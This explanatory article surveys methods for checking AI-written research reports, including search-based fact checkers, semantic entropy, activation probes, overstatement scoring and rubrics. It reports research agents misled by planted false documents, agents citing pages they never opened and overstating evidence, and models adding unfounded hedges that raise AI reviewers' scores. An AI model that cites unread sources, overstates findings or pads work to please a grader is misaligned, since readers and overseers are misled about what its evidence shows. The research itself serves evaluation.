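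When the agents could retrieve three documents, they adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports if the documents looked like research papers, compared with 37.5% if they looked like social media posts. Agents were misled in 85.5% of reports when the documents arrived just before they wrote the report, about twice the share when the documents were present from the start.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search, including the three behind these agents, all rejected as misleading when asked about them directly. The agents evidently didn't apply the same scrutiny while researching. A support checker wouldn't catch the resulting errors, because the false document supports the false claim. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the relevant passage and the reliability of the source.

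### Queries, snippets and verdicts

Two programs from 2024, SAFE and VeriScore, are well-known early examples of checking long AI-written texts by web search. Both first divide the text into claims. SAFE then takes each claim through a short loop:

1. A language model writes a search query.
2. Google returns a list of pages, each with a *snippet*, or short extract.
3. The model repeats these steps, making five searches by default.
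4. It decides whether the snippets support the claim.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared SAFE with human annotators who had full internet access. On 786 facts from AI-written biographies, SAFE's verdicts matched the majority of three annotators 84.5% of the time. The verdicts of FActScore, which checks facts against a single Wikipedia page, matched 70.0% of the time. In one case, FActScore rejected a correct statement about who directed a film because the page it used was about one of the actors.

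SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per biography. Zhao and colleagues built a cheaper program that first checks facts against a Wikipedia page, then runs one Google search for each fact the page doesn't support. It agreed with the annotators 89.3% of the time, and took seven minutes and cost $0.07 per biography. They suggest that SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and that snippets can mislead when they lack context.

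VeriScore uses the claim as a search query and retrieves up to ten results. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) asked people to judge 320 claims from such results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 3%. For the other 42%, the results were inconclusive, often because the claim was too vague to check. One such claim mentioned a 2019 review of nicotine research without identifying it.

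Song and colleagues merged contradicted claims with inconclusive ones into one verdict, "unsupported", because contradictions were rare. Only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims in their sample were contradicted, so the verdict rarely means that a claim is false.

Researchers still use this approach to score AI-written text. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, running on GPT-5, as its main measure. Some newer benchmarks use more than snippets. The checker in *DailyReport* (2026) opens web pages and uses both the sources a report cites and others it finds. The checker in *MiroEval* (2026) also searches any files supplied with the task.

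Search snippets could easily mislead a checker. Suppose a search for the memo's claim, "Most districts now use AI tutors", returns a manufacturer's page with almost the same words and a government survey. The survey's snippet describes only how officials chose the districts, while its main finding, that 38% of districts use an AI tutor, is on page 12. A checker that reads only the snippets could pass the claim based on the manufacturer's page.

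### How DeepFact checks a claim

Huang and colleagues designed their agent, DeepFact-Eval, for research reports, where the evidence for a claim may be deep inside a document or spread across several. It checks one sentence at a time:

1. It reads the whole report to establish what the sentence refers to.
2. It writes up to five different search queries, to find a wide range of documents.
3. It retrieves the documents through Google, and a cheaper model summarizes each one.
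4. It writes follow-up questions for each document, to recover details that the summary left out.
5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it can search once more.
6. It returns a verdict of "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory", with reasons drawn from the documents.

A sentence counts as supported only if sources back every part of it and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part. This test is stricter than checking a claim against its citation, because the agent has to weigh sources against one another.

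The first step for the memo would be to establish that "such tutors" means AI tutors. A follow-up question about the survey could then be what share of districts used one, and in which year. If the agent judged the survey more credible than the manufacturer, it would return "contradictory" and the editor could correct the sentence to 38%. If it found no survey, it should return "inconclusive". The editor would then have reason to cut the sentence or look further, but not to call it false.

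The agent can check claims only against existing publications. It couldn't verify the memo's 0.31, for example, because that figure comes from a new trial that nobody else has written about.

### How specialists did on planted claims

To test a checker, researchers need claims whose correct verdicts they already know. They usually ask experts to label each claim once. Huang and colleagues tested how reliable such labels are by hiding claims with known answers among the ones they gave to experts.

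The experts were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each wrote research questions on subjects they had published on, received AI-written reports answering them, and chose the three they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, so there were apparently only five experts. They labelled about 40 claims per report, and the researchers chose those claims to favour important ones and likely errors.

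About a quarter of the claims were planted. The researchers made most of these by introducing an error into a sentence from the report. In one, they swapped the names of two studies, so each got credit for the other's finding. In another, they changed "one in 1,000" bacterial cells to "one in every 300". In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors in students' listening scores to the "primary factor". The other planted claims were narrow, correct statements that they had checked against their citations.

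The experts knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 87 of the 143 planted claims correctly (60.8%). Someone who rejected every planted claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were false, but the experts had no way of knowing how many were false.

The experts did much better when they audited an AI agent's work. In each of three further rounds, they saw an agent's verdicts and reasons, and changed their own verdict if the agent's evidence was stronger. The researchers warned them that both the agent and their own earlier answers could be wrong.

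| Round | Agent audited | Planted claims the experts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent, with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The experts did more than copy the agent. The agent was right about 73% of the planted claims in round 1, so experts and agent together did better than either alone. The experts corrected 22% of their verdicts after seeing a correct one from the agent. They kept a correct verdict when the agent's was wrong in 13% of cases, and gave up a correct verdict in 3%. Both were wrong about another 11% of claims, and the audit fixed none of those.

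The experts revisited the same claims in every round, which may account for some of the improvement. But a second look alone wouldn't explain why they switched to correct verdicts much more often than to wrong ones.

### What this means for benchmarks labelled once

If a benchmark's labels were right 61% of the time, a perfect checker would score 61% and appear barely better than guessing. A worse checker could score higher by making the same mistakes as the annotators. Any benchmark that people have labelled only once could have this problem, and a checker's score alone isn't enough to tell how serious it is.

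The 61% figure doesn't apply to every benchmark, because it comes from a handful of experts and from claims that the researchers had altered to be deceptive. People probably label simpler claims more accurately. But using several annotators doesn't necessarily prevent labeling errors. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the main annotator, which can increase agreement without improving accuracy.

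The benchmark DeepFact-Bench keeps its labels open to revision. Each label comes with a written reason. When a new checker disagrees with a label, it must submit evidence, and an auditor decides which side has the better case. The researchers then score the checker against the revised labels. Because the labels can change, scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the benchmark.

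Revising the labels risks shifting them towards the habits of the agents that challenge them. The researchers plan to keep testing the auditors with planted claims and to bring experts back whenever changes affect more than 5% of the verdicts.

### Accuracy and cost

The table gives results on the benchmark's 621 test claims. All checkers used GPT-4.1 except where noted, and "unsupported" includes contradicted and inconclusive claims.

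| Checker | Verdicts that are right | Supported claims passed | Passes that are right | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% | Negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | 67.7% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | Negligible |
| FIRE, which searches until it is confident | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
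| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% | Not given |

About 60% of the test claims were supported, so a program that passed every claim would have done slightly better than any of the four older checkers. SAFE did far worse here than on biographies. It flagged 59% of the supported claims, mainly because snippets rarely contained the evidence. GPT-Researcher often passed unsupported claims because a source was on the same topic.

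DeepFact-Eval's scores may be somewhat inflated. In rounds 2 and 3, the experts revised the benchmark's labels while reading DeepFact-Eval's verdicts and reasons, so any wrong verdict they accepted is now scored as correct. The table's figures for the full agent and the GPT-5 version come from the two systems that the experts audited.

Huang and colleagues also tested the agent on older benchmarks. It agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench. After people examined the disagreements, the researchers estimated its accuracy at 94.7% and 93.0%. In one case, SciFact labelled "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true because a study had found no convincing link for common variants of the gene. But a rare variant does raise the risk, so the agent was right to reject the claim.

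The adjusted figures are probably too high because the researchers reexamined only the disagreements, so any claims that both the agent and the benchmark got wrong still count as correct. The SciFact estimate also assumes that experts would have sided with the agent as often in seven cases they couldn't resolve as in the cases they could.

For a report with 300 claims, the costs work out as follows:

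- One claim at a time: 300 × $1.16 = $348, with about 50 wrong verdicts.
- Ten claims at a time: 300 × $0.21 = $63, with about 71 wrong verdicts.

The cheaper version saves money by researching related claims together, but it is more likely to miss errors. The figures in the table imply that it catches only about 60% of unsupported claims, while the full version catches more than three-quarters. That difference matters more to an editor than the seven-point difference in overall accuracy. It might be sensible to pay for the full check only on the claims that the report's conclusions depend on.

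Expert labour costs more than either version. Building the benchmark took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. At the experts' average pay of about $30 an hour, that is nearly $13 per claim.

Searching for evidence after the report is finished also can't correct every error from a false source. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a second agent searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report and corrected it. The share of reports with false conclusions fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 20–58%. The checking agent searched the same collection of pages, including the false documents, so it could find them again and accept them.

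### Asking the model again

Because searching is slow and expensive, researchers have also looked for signs of error in the model's behaviour. One method is to ask it the same question several times. If the answers agree, the model probably learned the fact, and if they vary, it may be guessing. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that samples several outputs and flags sentences that conflict with them.

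Counting different wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. *Semantic entropy* then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

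SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, and the sum covers all the groups. If the model's probabilities aren't available, p(c) can be the share of sampled answers in the group.

For example, suppose a model is asked ten times which mutation the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and it answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, six times and KRAS G12D four times. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or 0.67. If all ten answers agreed it would be 0, and if all ten differed it would be ln 10, or 2.30.

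Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. Semantic entropy can also overstate doubt, as in one test where it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service was launched.

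A report needs an extra step, because a model that rewrites a paragraph may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split the paragraph into claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sample three new answers to each question and compare them with the original claim. For the memo's "two years", the question might be "How long did the gain last?" If the new answers were two years, one year and two months, they and the original would form three groups with an entropy of 1.04, where the maximum for four answers is 1.39.

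Semantic entropy is less accurate on long texts. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B of 0.81 on trivia questions, 0.71 on long factual answers and 0.60 on long medical ones.

One reason may be that a model becomes less uncertain when it builds on its own false claims. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied runs of consecutive false claims in long answers by four small models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first. A checker that relied on entropy would therefore be weakest on the later claims, which were almost four times as numerous as the first ones. *IUQ* (2026) addresses this by raising the uncertainty assigned to claims that follow an inconsistent one. The increase is smaller for claims further from the inconsistent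 one.

It is less clear how much one error causes the next. Zhao and colleagues put an error in the first sentence of biographies and had GPT-4o continue them. The accuracy of the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point, and later sentences were no less accurate than usual. Longer biographies were less accurate, with 94.5% of facts correct at 100 words and 90.5% at about 500, but the researchers concluded that this was because the model was running out of facts it had learned well.

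### Reading the model's activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for signs of error in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. It takes the activations h at each word or part of a word and calculates the probability of an error:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe learns the weights w and the constant b during training, and the function σ converts the result of the calculation to a number between 0 and 1. The calculation is small enough for the probe to flag an invented name or date as the model writes it.

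Training a probe requires many labelled examples. Obeso and colleagues had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each name, date, citation and similar detail as supported or not. On Llama-3.3-70B's long factual answers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

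That is still not accurate enough to rely on. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the better version caught 72% of the unsupported details. In a report with 1,000 such details, 50 of them wrong, it would catch 36 and wrongly flag 95 correct ones, so only 27% of its flags would be right. In a test that used a probe to stop models from giving doubtful answers, substantially reducing errors also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

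The labels were imperfect too. In one test, the labelling system caught 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The probe's scores measure agreement with labels like these, so its true accuracy is uncertain.

Other results are less favourable to probes. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), measures based on a model's output confidence beat probes on every tested model with more than 410 million parameters. The main advantage of probes there was that they could give a warning before the model started to answer. Training data may explain some of the difference between the studies. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts.

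Probes also require access to a model's activations, which the makers of commercial models usually don't provide. A checker can instead run the finished text through an open model that has a probe. Obeso and colleagues found that this usually lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04, though their tests covered only open models.

A more basic limitation is that these probes learn to recognize false details, but many errors combine real details incorrectly. The planted claim described above swaps the names of two real studies, so it contains no invented name to find. The memo's sentence about districts has no name, date or figure for a probe to check.

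### Errors the model makes every time

Semantic entropy and similar methods measure a model's uncertainty rather than its accuracy. If a model learned from faulty sources that the first Moon landing was in 1968, it may give that year ten times out of ten. The entropy would be 0, the same as if it had given the correct year every time. *TrAC* (2026) points out that a unanimous vote gives the same confidence to a correct answer and a repeated mistake. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method isn't designed to catch such consistent errors.

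Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly detectors do on such errors. They counted an error as *self-consistent* if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the model's main answer. The table gives the AUROC range across four models and two sets of short questions.

| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
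| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was about as good as guessing on self-consistent errors, and sometimes worse. Probes did better but still lost accuracy. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

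Using a second model helps because different models tend to make different consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that when one model consistently made an error, a larger model from another developer consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But they tested the models on trivia and science questions with short answers. Two models might well repeat the same false claim if it is widespread on the web, such as an exaggerated estimate of how many school districts use AI tutors.

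Repeated sampling is even less useful when the model can read the source. If the memo's agent had copied its claim about districts from the manufacturer's page, it would probably give the same answer every time it reread that page, even if the page was wrong. An editor could start with the claims on which the model's answers vary most, but would still need to check the rest.

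## Whether conclusions are stronger than the evidence

The memo concludes, "AI tutors therefore raise attainment". Suppose the agent has corrected its other mistakes, and the conclusion now follows this paragraph:

> The trial covered fifth-grade pupils and lasted eight weeks. Pupils with the tutor scored higher on the spring test than pupils without it. In an earlier study, pupils with a tutor completed twice as much homework.

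Every sentence in the paragraph would pass a support check. But the conclusion covers all AI tutors, all grades and any length of use, while the trial tested one tutor in one grade for eight weeks. The conclusion is an *overstatement*, a claim stronger or broader than its evidence warrants. A support checker has nothing to compare it with, because the agent drew it from several findings and cited no source. A web search might even confirm it, since an overstated conclusion can be true.

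Unlike fabrication, overstatement starts from real evidence. It also differs from contradiction, which is common too. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI-written conclusions with published medical reviews and found that 44.8% to 84.0% of the conclusions, depending on the system, contained a fact that contradicted the review.

Honest simplification also leaves out details, without changing what the reader would conclude. The memo can omit the name of the spring test, but it can't safely omit the pupils' grade level, because a head teacher might then buy the tutor for much younger pupils. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, point out that broad statements are legitimate when the evidence warrants them, and can make science easier to follow.

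### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, study a form of overstatement that they call *smoothing*. A claim is smoothed if it is a conclusion drawn from a body of evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of it, and the whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. Their checker, SmoothScore, uses language models throughout:

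1. It extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, in the report's own words. It keeps every hedge and condition, since dropping them would make the report look more overstated than it is.
2. For each conclusion, two agents read the documents that the report cites. A support agent collects findings that back the conclusion, and a skeptic agent collects findings that contradict or limit it. Each finding comes with a quotation and a rating of its strength.
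3. It identifies the *aspects* of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as cost or performance, and merges duplicates.
4. It files each finding under the aspect it concerns, so that evidence for and against the same point is together.
5. A judge, GPT-5, reads the conclusion and the sorted evidence, and gives a score from 1 to 5.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion match the evidence. These invented examples show how the scale might apply to the tutoring trial.

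| Score | Change needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "Fifth-graders who used this tutor for eight weeks scored higher on the spring test" |
| 2 | Add a caveat | "This tutor raised fifth-graders' test scores", without the length of the trial |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison | "AI tutors raise attainment" |
| 4 | Narrow it substantially or call the evidence mixed | "AI tutors raise attainment in every grade", when other cited trials found no gain |
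| 5 | Replace it | "Schools with AI tutors need fewer teachers" |

The judge must not just count findings. One report predicted that rewarding models for verifiably correct answers would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The agents collected 61 findings for this conclusion and 77 against it, but it scored only 2. Most of the objections showed that the method wouldn't work everywhere, but the report hadn't claimed that it would.

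Another report scored 4 for concluding that one way of building image-generating models was more promising than its main rival. The evidence was mixed, even within one paper that the report cited as support. In that paper, people preferred the images from the favoured approach, but it did worse on an automatic benchmark.

### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues scored reports by seven systems on questions from four datasets. The table gives the range across the datasets.

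| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST, an open research agent | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu, an open research agent | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 23–35% |

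In every case, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, meaning they needed more than an added caveat. Scores of 5 were rare, which is consistent with these conclusions usually overstating real evidence.

Some reports combined findings that nobody had tested together. One took three techniques that can each make a model faster in some settings and concluded that using all three would prevent slowdowns in very large models. Other reports left out the conditions of an experiment, or stated that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that it only reduces. Questions that ask which of two approaches is more promising seem to encourage overstatement, because the agent has to choose one and defend it.

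The agents also often cited pages they had not opened. On one dataset, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it had opened none of them. It worked mainly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, which can easily leave out a study's limitations. Sonnet 5 opened 2% of its cited pages, but its search tool returns encrypted page content, so the researchers couldn't tell how much it had read.

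Opening the cited pages doesn't by itself keep conclusions from being stronger than the evidence. On the same dataset, QUEST opened 74% of its cited pages, and 55% of its conclusions still scored 3 or more. QUEST uses a separate model to read each page and return only the parts relevant to its search, which may remove the source's qualifications.

The researchers then had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again. They gave the agents the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to keep conclusions in line with the evidence, or both. The instructions were to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements, avoid combining separate findings into stronger conclusions, and avoid conclusive language that the sources didn't justify.

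| What the agent had | Luna: conclusions scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions closely match what SmoothScore penalizes, so some improvement was likely. But they worked much better when the agents also had the documents, presumably because an agent can't report a limitation it hasn't seen.

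### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions by hand, without knowing which system had written each one. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with one of them almost as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and a score within one point 93% of the time. However, both researchers had helped design the measure, and the 73 conclusions came from only three of the seven systems.

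GPT-5 and the annotator agreed less on which conclusions were seriously overstated. The annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored that high, so the percentages for the seven systems could be quite inaccurate.

The scores also depend on the judge. On the hand-scored conclusions, Gemini Deep Research averaged 2.71 from the annotator, 3.04 from GPT-5, 3.83 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.42 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four judges ranked Gemini Deep Research as the most overstated, DR Tulu next and Luna last. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the scores or the gaps between them, at least for these three systems. The annotator scored DR Tulu only 0.20 points above Luna, while GPT-5 scored it 0.89 above.

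Singha Roy and colleagues tested the collected evidence separately by having Luna and Sonnet 5 use it to revise their reports. Scores on expert-written checklists rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points out of 100, slightly more than when the agents had the full documents. The support and skeptic agents evidently find useful material, but this test doesn't show how much they miss.

Like a support check, SmoothScore considers only the documents a report cites, so it can't catch a one-sided choice of sources.

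### Summaries that generalise beyond the study

A summary of a single study can overstate it too. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten language models, the newest of which they tested in March 2025. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
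- It reported the result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

One abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the dose, the comparison and the period, and added a claim about safety.

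The table gives the number of generalised conclusions in summaries of 100 medical abstracts. Only 20 of the abstracts had one.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models generalise more. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why.

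They also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with experts' summaries. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is too strong because odds and probabilities differ when an outcome is common. If 30% of the experts' summaries had generalised, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, just over twice the share.

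These results show that the summaries were broader than the originals, but not that the broader claims were unjustified. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess which claims the evidence supported, and a change to the present tense is sometimes harmless. All the models they tested are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

### Comparing hedges and scope

A checker could look for this kind of broadening by recording the same details for the source and the conclusion. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes a general form for such a record:

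C = Claim(h, s, b, m)

Here h is the hypothesis, s is the strength of the claim, b is the boundary within which it applies, and m is its status, such as "possible" or "demonstrated". If any part goes beyond the evidence, the system can weaken that part. For the memo, a more detailed record might look like this:

| Detail | Trial | Memo's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Fifth-grade pupils | Not stated |
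| Treatment | One AI tutor | AI tutors |
| Period | Eight weeks | Not stated |
| Outcome | Spring test scores | Attainment |
| Wording | "scored higher" | "raise" |

The checker would flag the missing grade and period, the change from one tutor to all tutors, and the change from one test to attainment in general. "Raise" also implies causation, which is reasonable if the trial assigned pupils to the tutor at random. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024), human annotators made similar comparisons. In one of the examples used to train them, a finding about conversations with fathers became one about parents.

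Simple patterns can catch some overclaims. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a system for writing medical reviews that scans its drafts for 12 kinds of overclaim. Examples include claiming a "long-term survival benefit" from 12 months of data, claiming that a drug is better than one it was never compared with, and reporting "no difference" when the trials were too small to detect one. The wording alone often doesn't show whether a claim is too strong, since "caused" may be right for a randomized trial and wrong for an observational study. Lin and Yeh haven't measured how often their system's flags are right or how many overclaims it misses.

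Counting hedges such as "may" and "suggests" is also unreliable. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) found that the number of hedges in a sentence doesn't necessarily match how certain the sentence seems to readers. For example, "One trial with 12 pupils found a gain" makes a modest claim without a hedge.

A trained model can assess the wording as a whole. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in its body, and scores each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). In one demonstration, two versions of a claim were scored against the same evidence. The version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1, and the one beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper had experiments but no proof. Language models supplied the scores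 used for training. In a check on 30 claims, agreement between those scores and two human evaluators was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, so small differences in score mean little.

Another approach checks whether a model's judgment of a study changes when it is also given the results. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* had GPT models judge whether 250 cancer trials were positive or negative. The best model had an F1 of 0.93 when given only the conclusions of the abstract, and 0.98 when also given the methods and results. If a trial looks positive from its conclusions but negative from its results, the conclusions may be misleading.

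The checker should read the full source where it can. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) found that journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts but overstate findings discussed in limitations sections. A checker with only the abstract couldn't detect those overstatements.

### Too many hedges

If a checker penalizes only overstatement, a writer can satisfy it by hedging everything. Some recent models already tend to hedge too much. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%. When asked only to polish the text, it added almost no unfounded qualifications.

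Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked a set of rewrites against the full papers. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, and both considered 13 of those warranted and one unnecessary. But of 60 added qualifications they checked, both found 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

AI reviewers still gave higher scores when the hedging was included. When Liao and colleagues removed only the added qualifications, soundness scores fell by an average of 1.12 points out of 10, though part of that drop may reflect other content lost in the removal. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's heavily qualified rewrites harder to read than its polished versions. An agent that revises its work to raise an AI reviewer's score could therefore produce a worse report, so a checker should also flag qualifications that have no basis in the evidence.

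### Whether the right strength is a matter of judgment

One objection to all these checks is that no rule determines how strong a conclusion should be. Every general conclusion goes beyond the cases studied, and experts can reasonably disagree about how far it should go. A teacher who sees no relevant difference between fifth and sixth grade may think it fair to apply the trial's result to both.

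Disagreement between judges gives this objection some force. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific AI agent, and had three language models judge each of the 1,602 runs. Overclaiming was the most common fault. At least one judge found it in 54.4% of runs, but all three found it in only 12.9%. Liao and colleagues also tried a language model that judged claims from a sheet of each paper's methods and results. Two people checked 12 claims it had labelled overstated and agreed with none of those labels.

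A checker can point to the condition a conclusion omits. Anyone can verify that the trial covered only fifth-graders and that the conclusion doesn't mention them. People still have to judge whether the omission matters, but they can discuss a specific omission more easily than a score of 3 or 4. They may also agree more when they have all the evidence. In Liao and colleagues' study, the students who read the full papers agreed fairly well, with agreement scores of 0.68 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

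The reply doesn't cover every case. A conclusion can include all its conditions and still be worded too confidently, for instance with "proves" when the evidence is a single small trial. The checker can also identify only conditions that appear in its evidence, so it may miss the pupils who left the trial, whom the memo never mentions.

A useful flag for the memo would therefore show the omissions and suggest a repair:

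```
claim:    AI tutors therefore raise attainment
omits:    fifth grade only; one tutor; eight weeks
evidence: "The trial covered fifth-grade pupils and lasted eight weeks"
repair:   In this trial, fifth-graders who used the tutor for
          eight weeks scored higher on the spring test
```

The editor might decide that the trial's length can go in a footnote but the grade has to be in the sentence.

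## What the document leaves out: rubrics and tests written in advance

Suppose the agent narrows its conclusion and corrects every other fault found so far. The main part of the memo might now read:

> The trial enrolled 240 fifth-grade pupils, 160 with the tutor and 80 without. After eight weeks, pupils with the tutor scored higher on the spring test, with an effect of 0.25. The trial was limited to one grade.

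Every sentence in the document is true and would pass the earlier checks, but the document omits that 72 pupils (30%) left before the test, 60 of whom had the tutor. If struggling pupils were the most likely to leave, the tutor group's average could have risen even if the tutor taught them nothing. For example, if seven of ten pupils would score 60 and the other three 40, their average would be 54, but it would rise to 60 if the three weakest left before the test.

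An *omission* is something missing from a document that readers need for the document's purpose. A checker can find one only by comparing the text with a separate specification of what it should contain, just as a software test needs an expected result set in advance. A template can require a Limitations section, but this memo already has one, so it would pass that check.

### Six test items for the memo

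A *rubric* lists what a good document must contain, and a judge, usually a language model, marks each item. It is best to write the items before reading the document, because someone who has read it may ask only for what it contains. The agent writing the document shouldn't see the items, because it could then write a sentence to satisfy each one.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, give each item a weight from −5 to 5. Negative weights are for faults, so meeting such an item costs points. A mark is 1 if the document meets the item, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 otherwise:

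score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

Here are six items for the memo, with invented weights.

| Item | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives the number of pupils in each group at the start | 3 | 1 |
| 2. Gives the number who left each group before the test | 5 | 0 |
| 3. Explains how the analysis treated pupils who left | 4 | 0 |
| 4. States the grade and the length of the trial | 4 | 1 |
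| 5. Gives the size of the effect and its margin of error | 4 | 0.5 |
| 6. Recommends the tutor for grades outside the trial | −4 | 0 |

The memo earns 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 points out of 20, or 45%. The failed items are more useful to an editor than the score, because items 2 and 3 show exactly what to add. A pass on item 2 would show only that the memo gives a number. If the agent wrote that nobody left, a judge without the data files might pass the item, so the new sentence would need its own support check.

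### How researchers build rubrics

Sharma and colleagues wrote 101 research requests on everyday and technical subjects, with 2,593 rubric items. One person drafted each request and its items, a second revised them with the first, and a third reviewed the result. They used no language model to write the items. The writers had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose subjects they knew, but were not necessarily specialists. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours, about 28 for each request.

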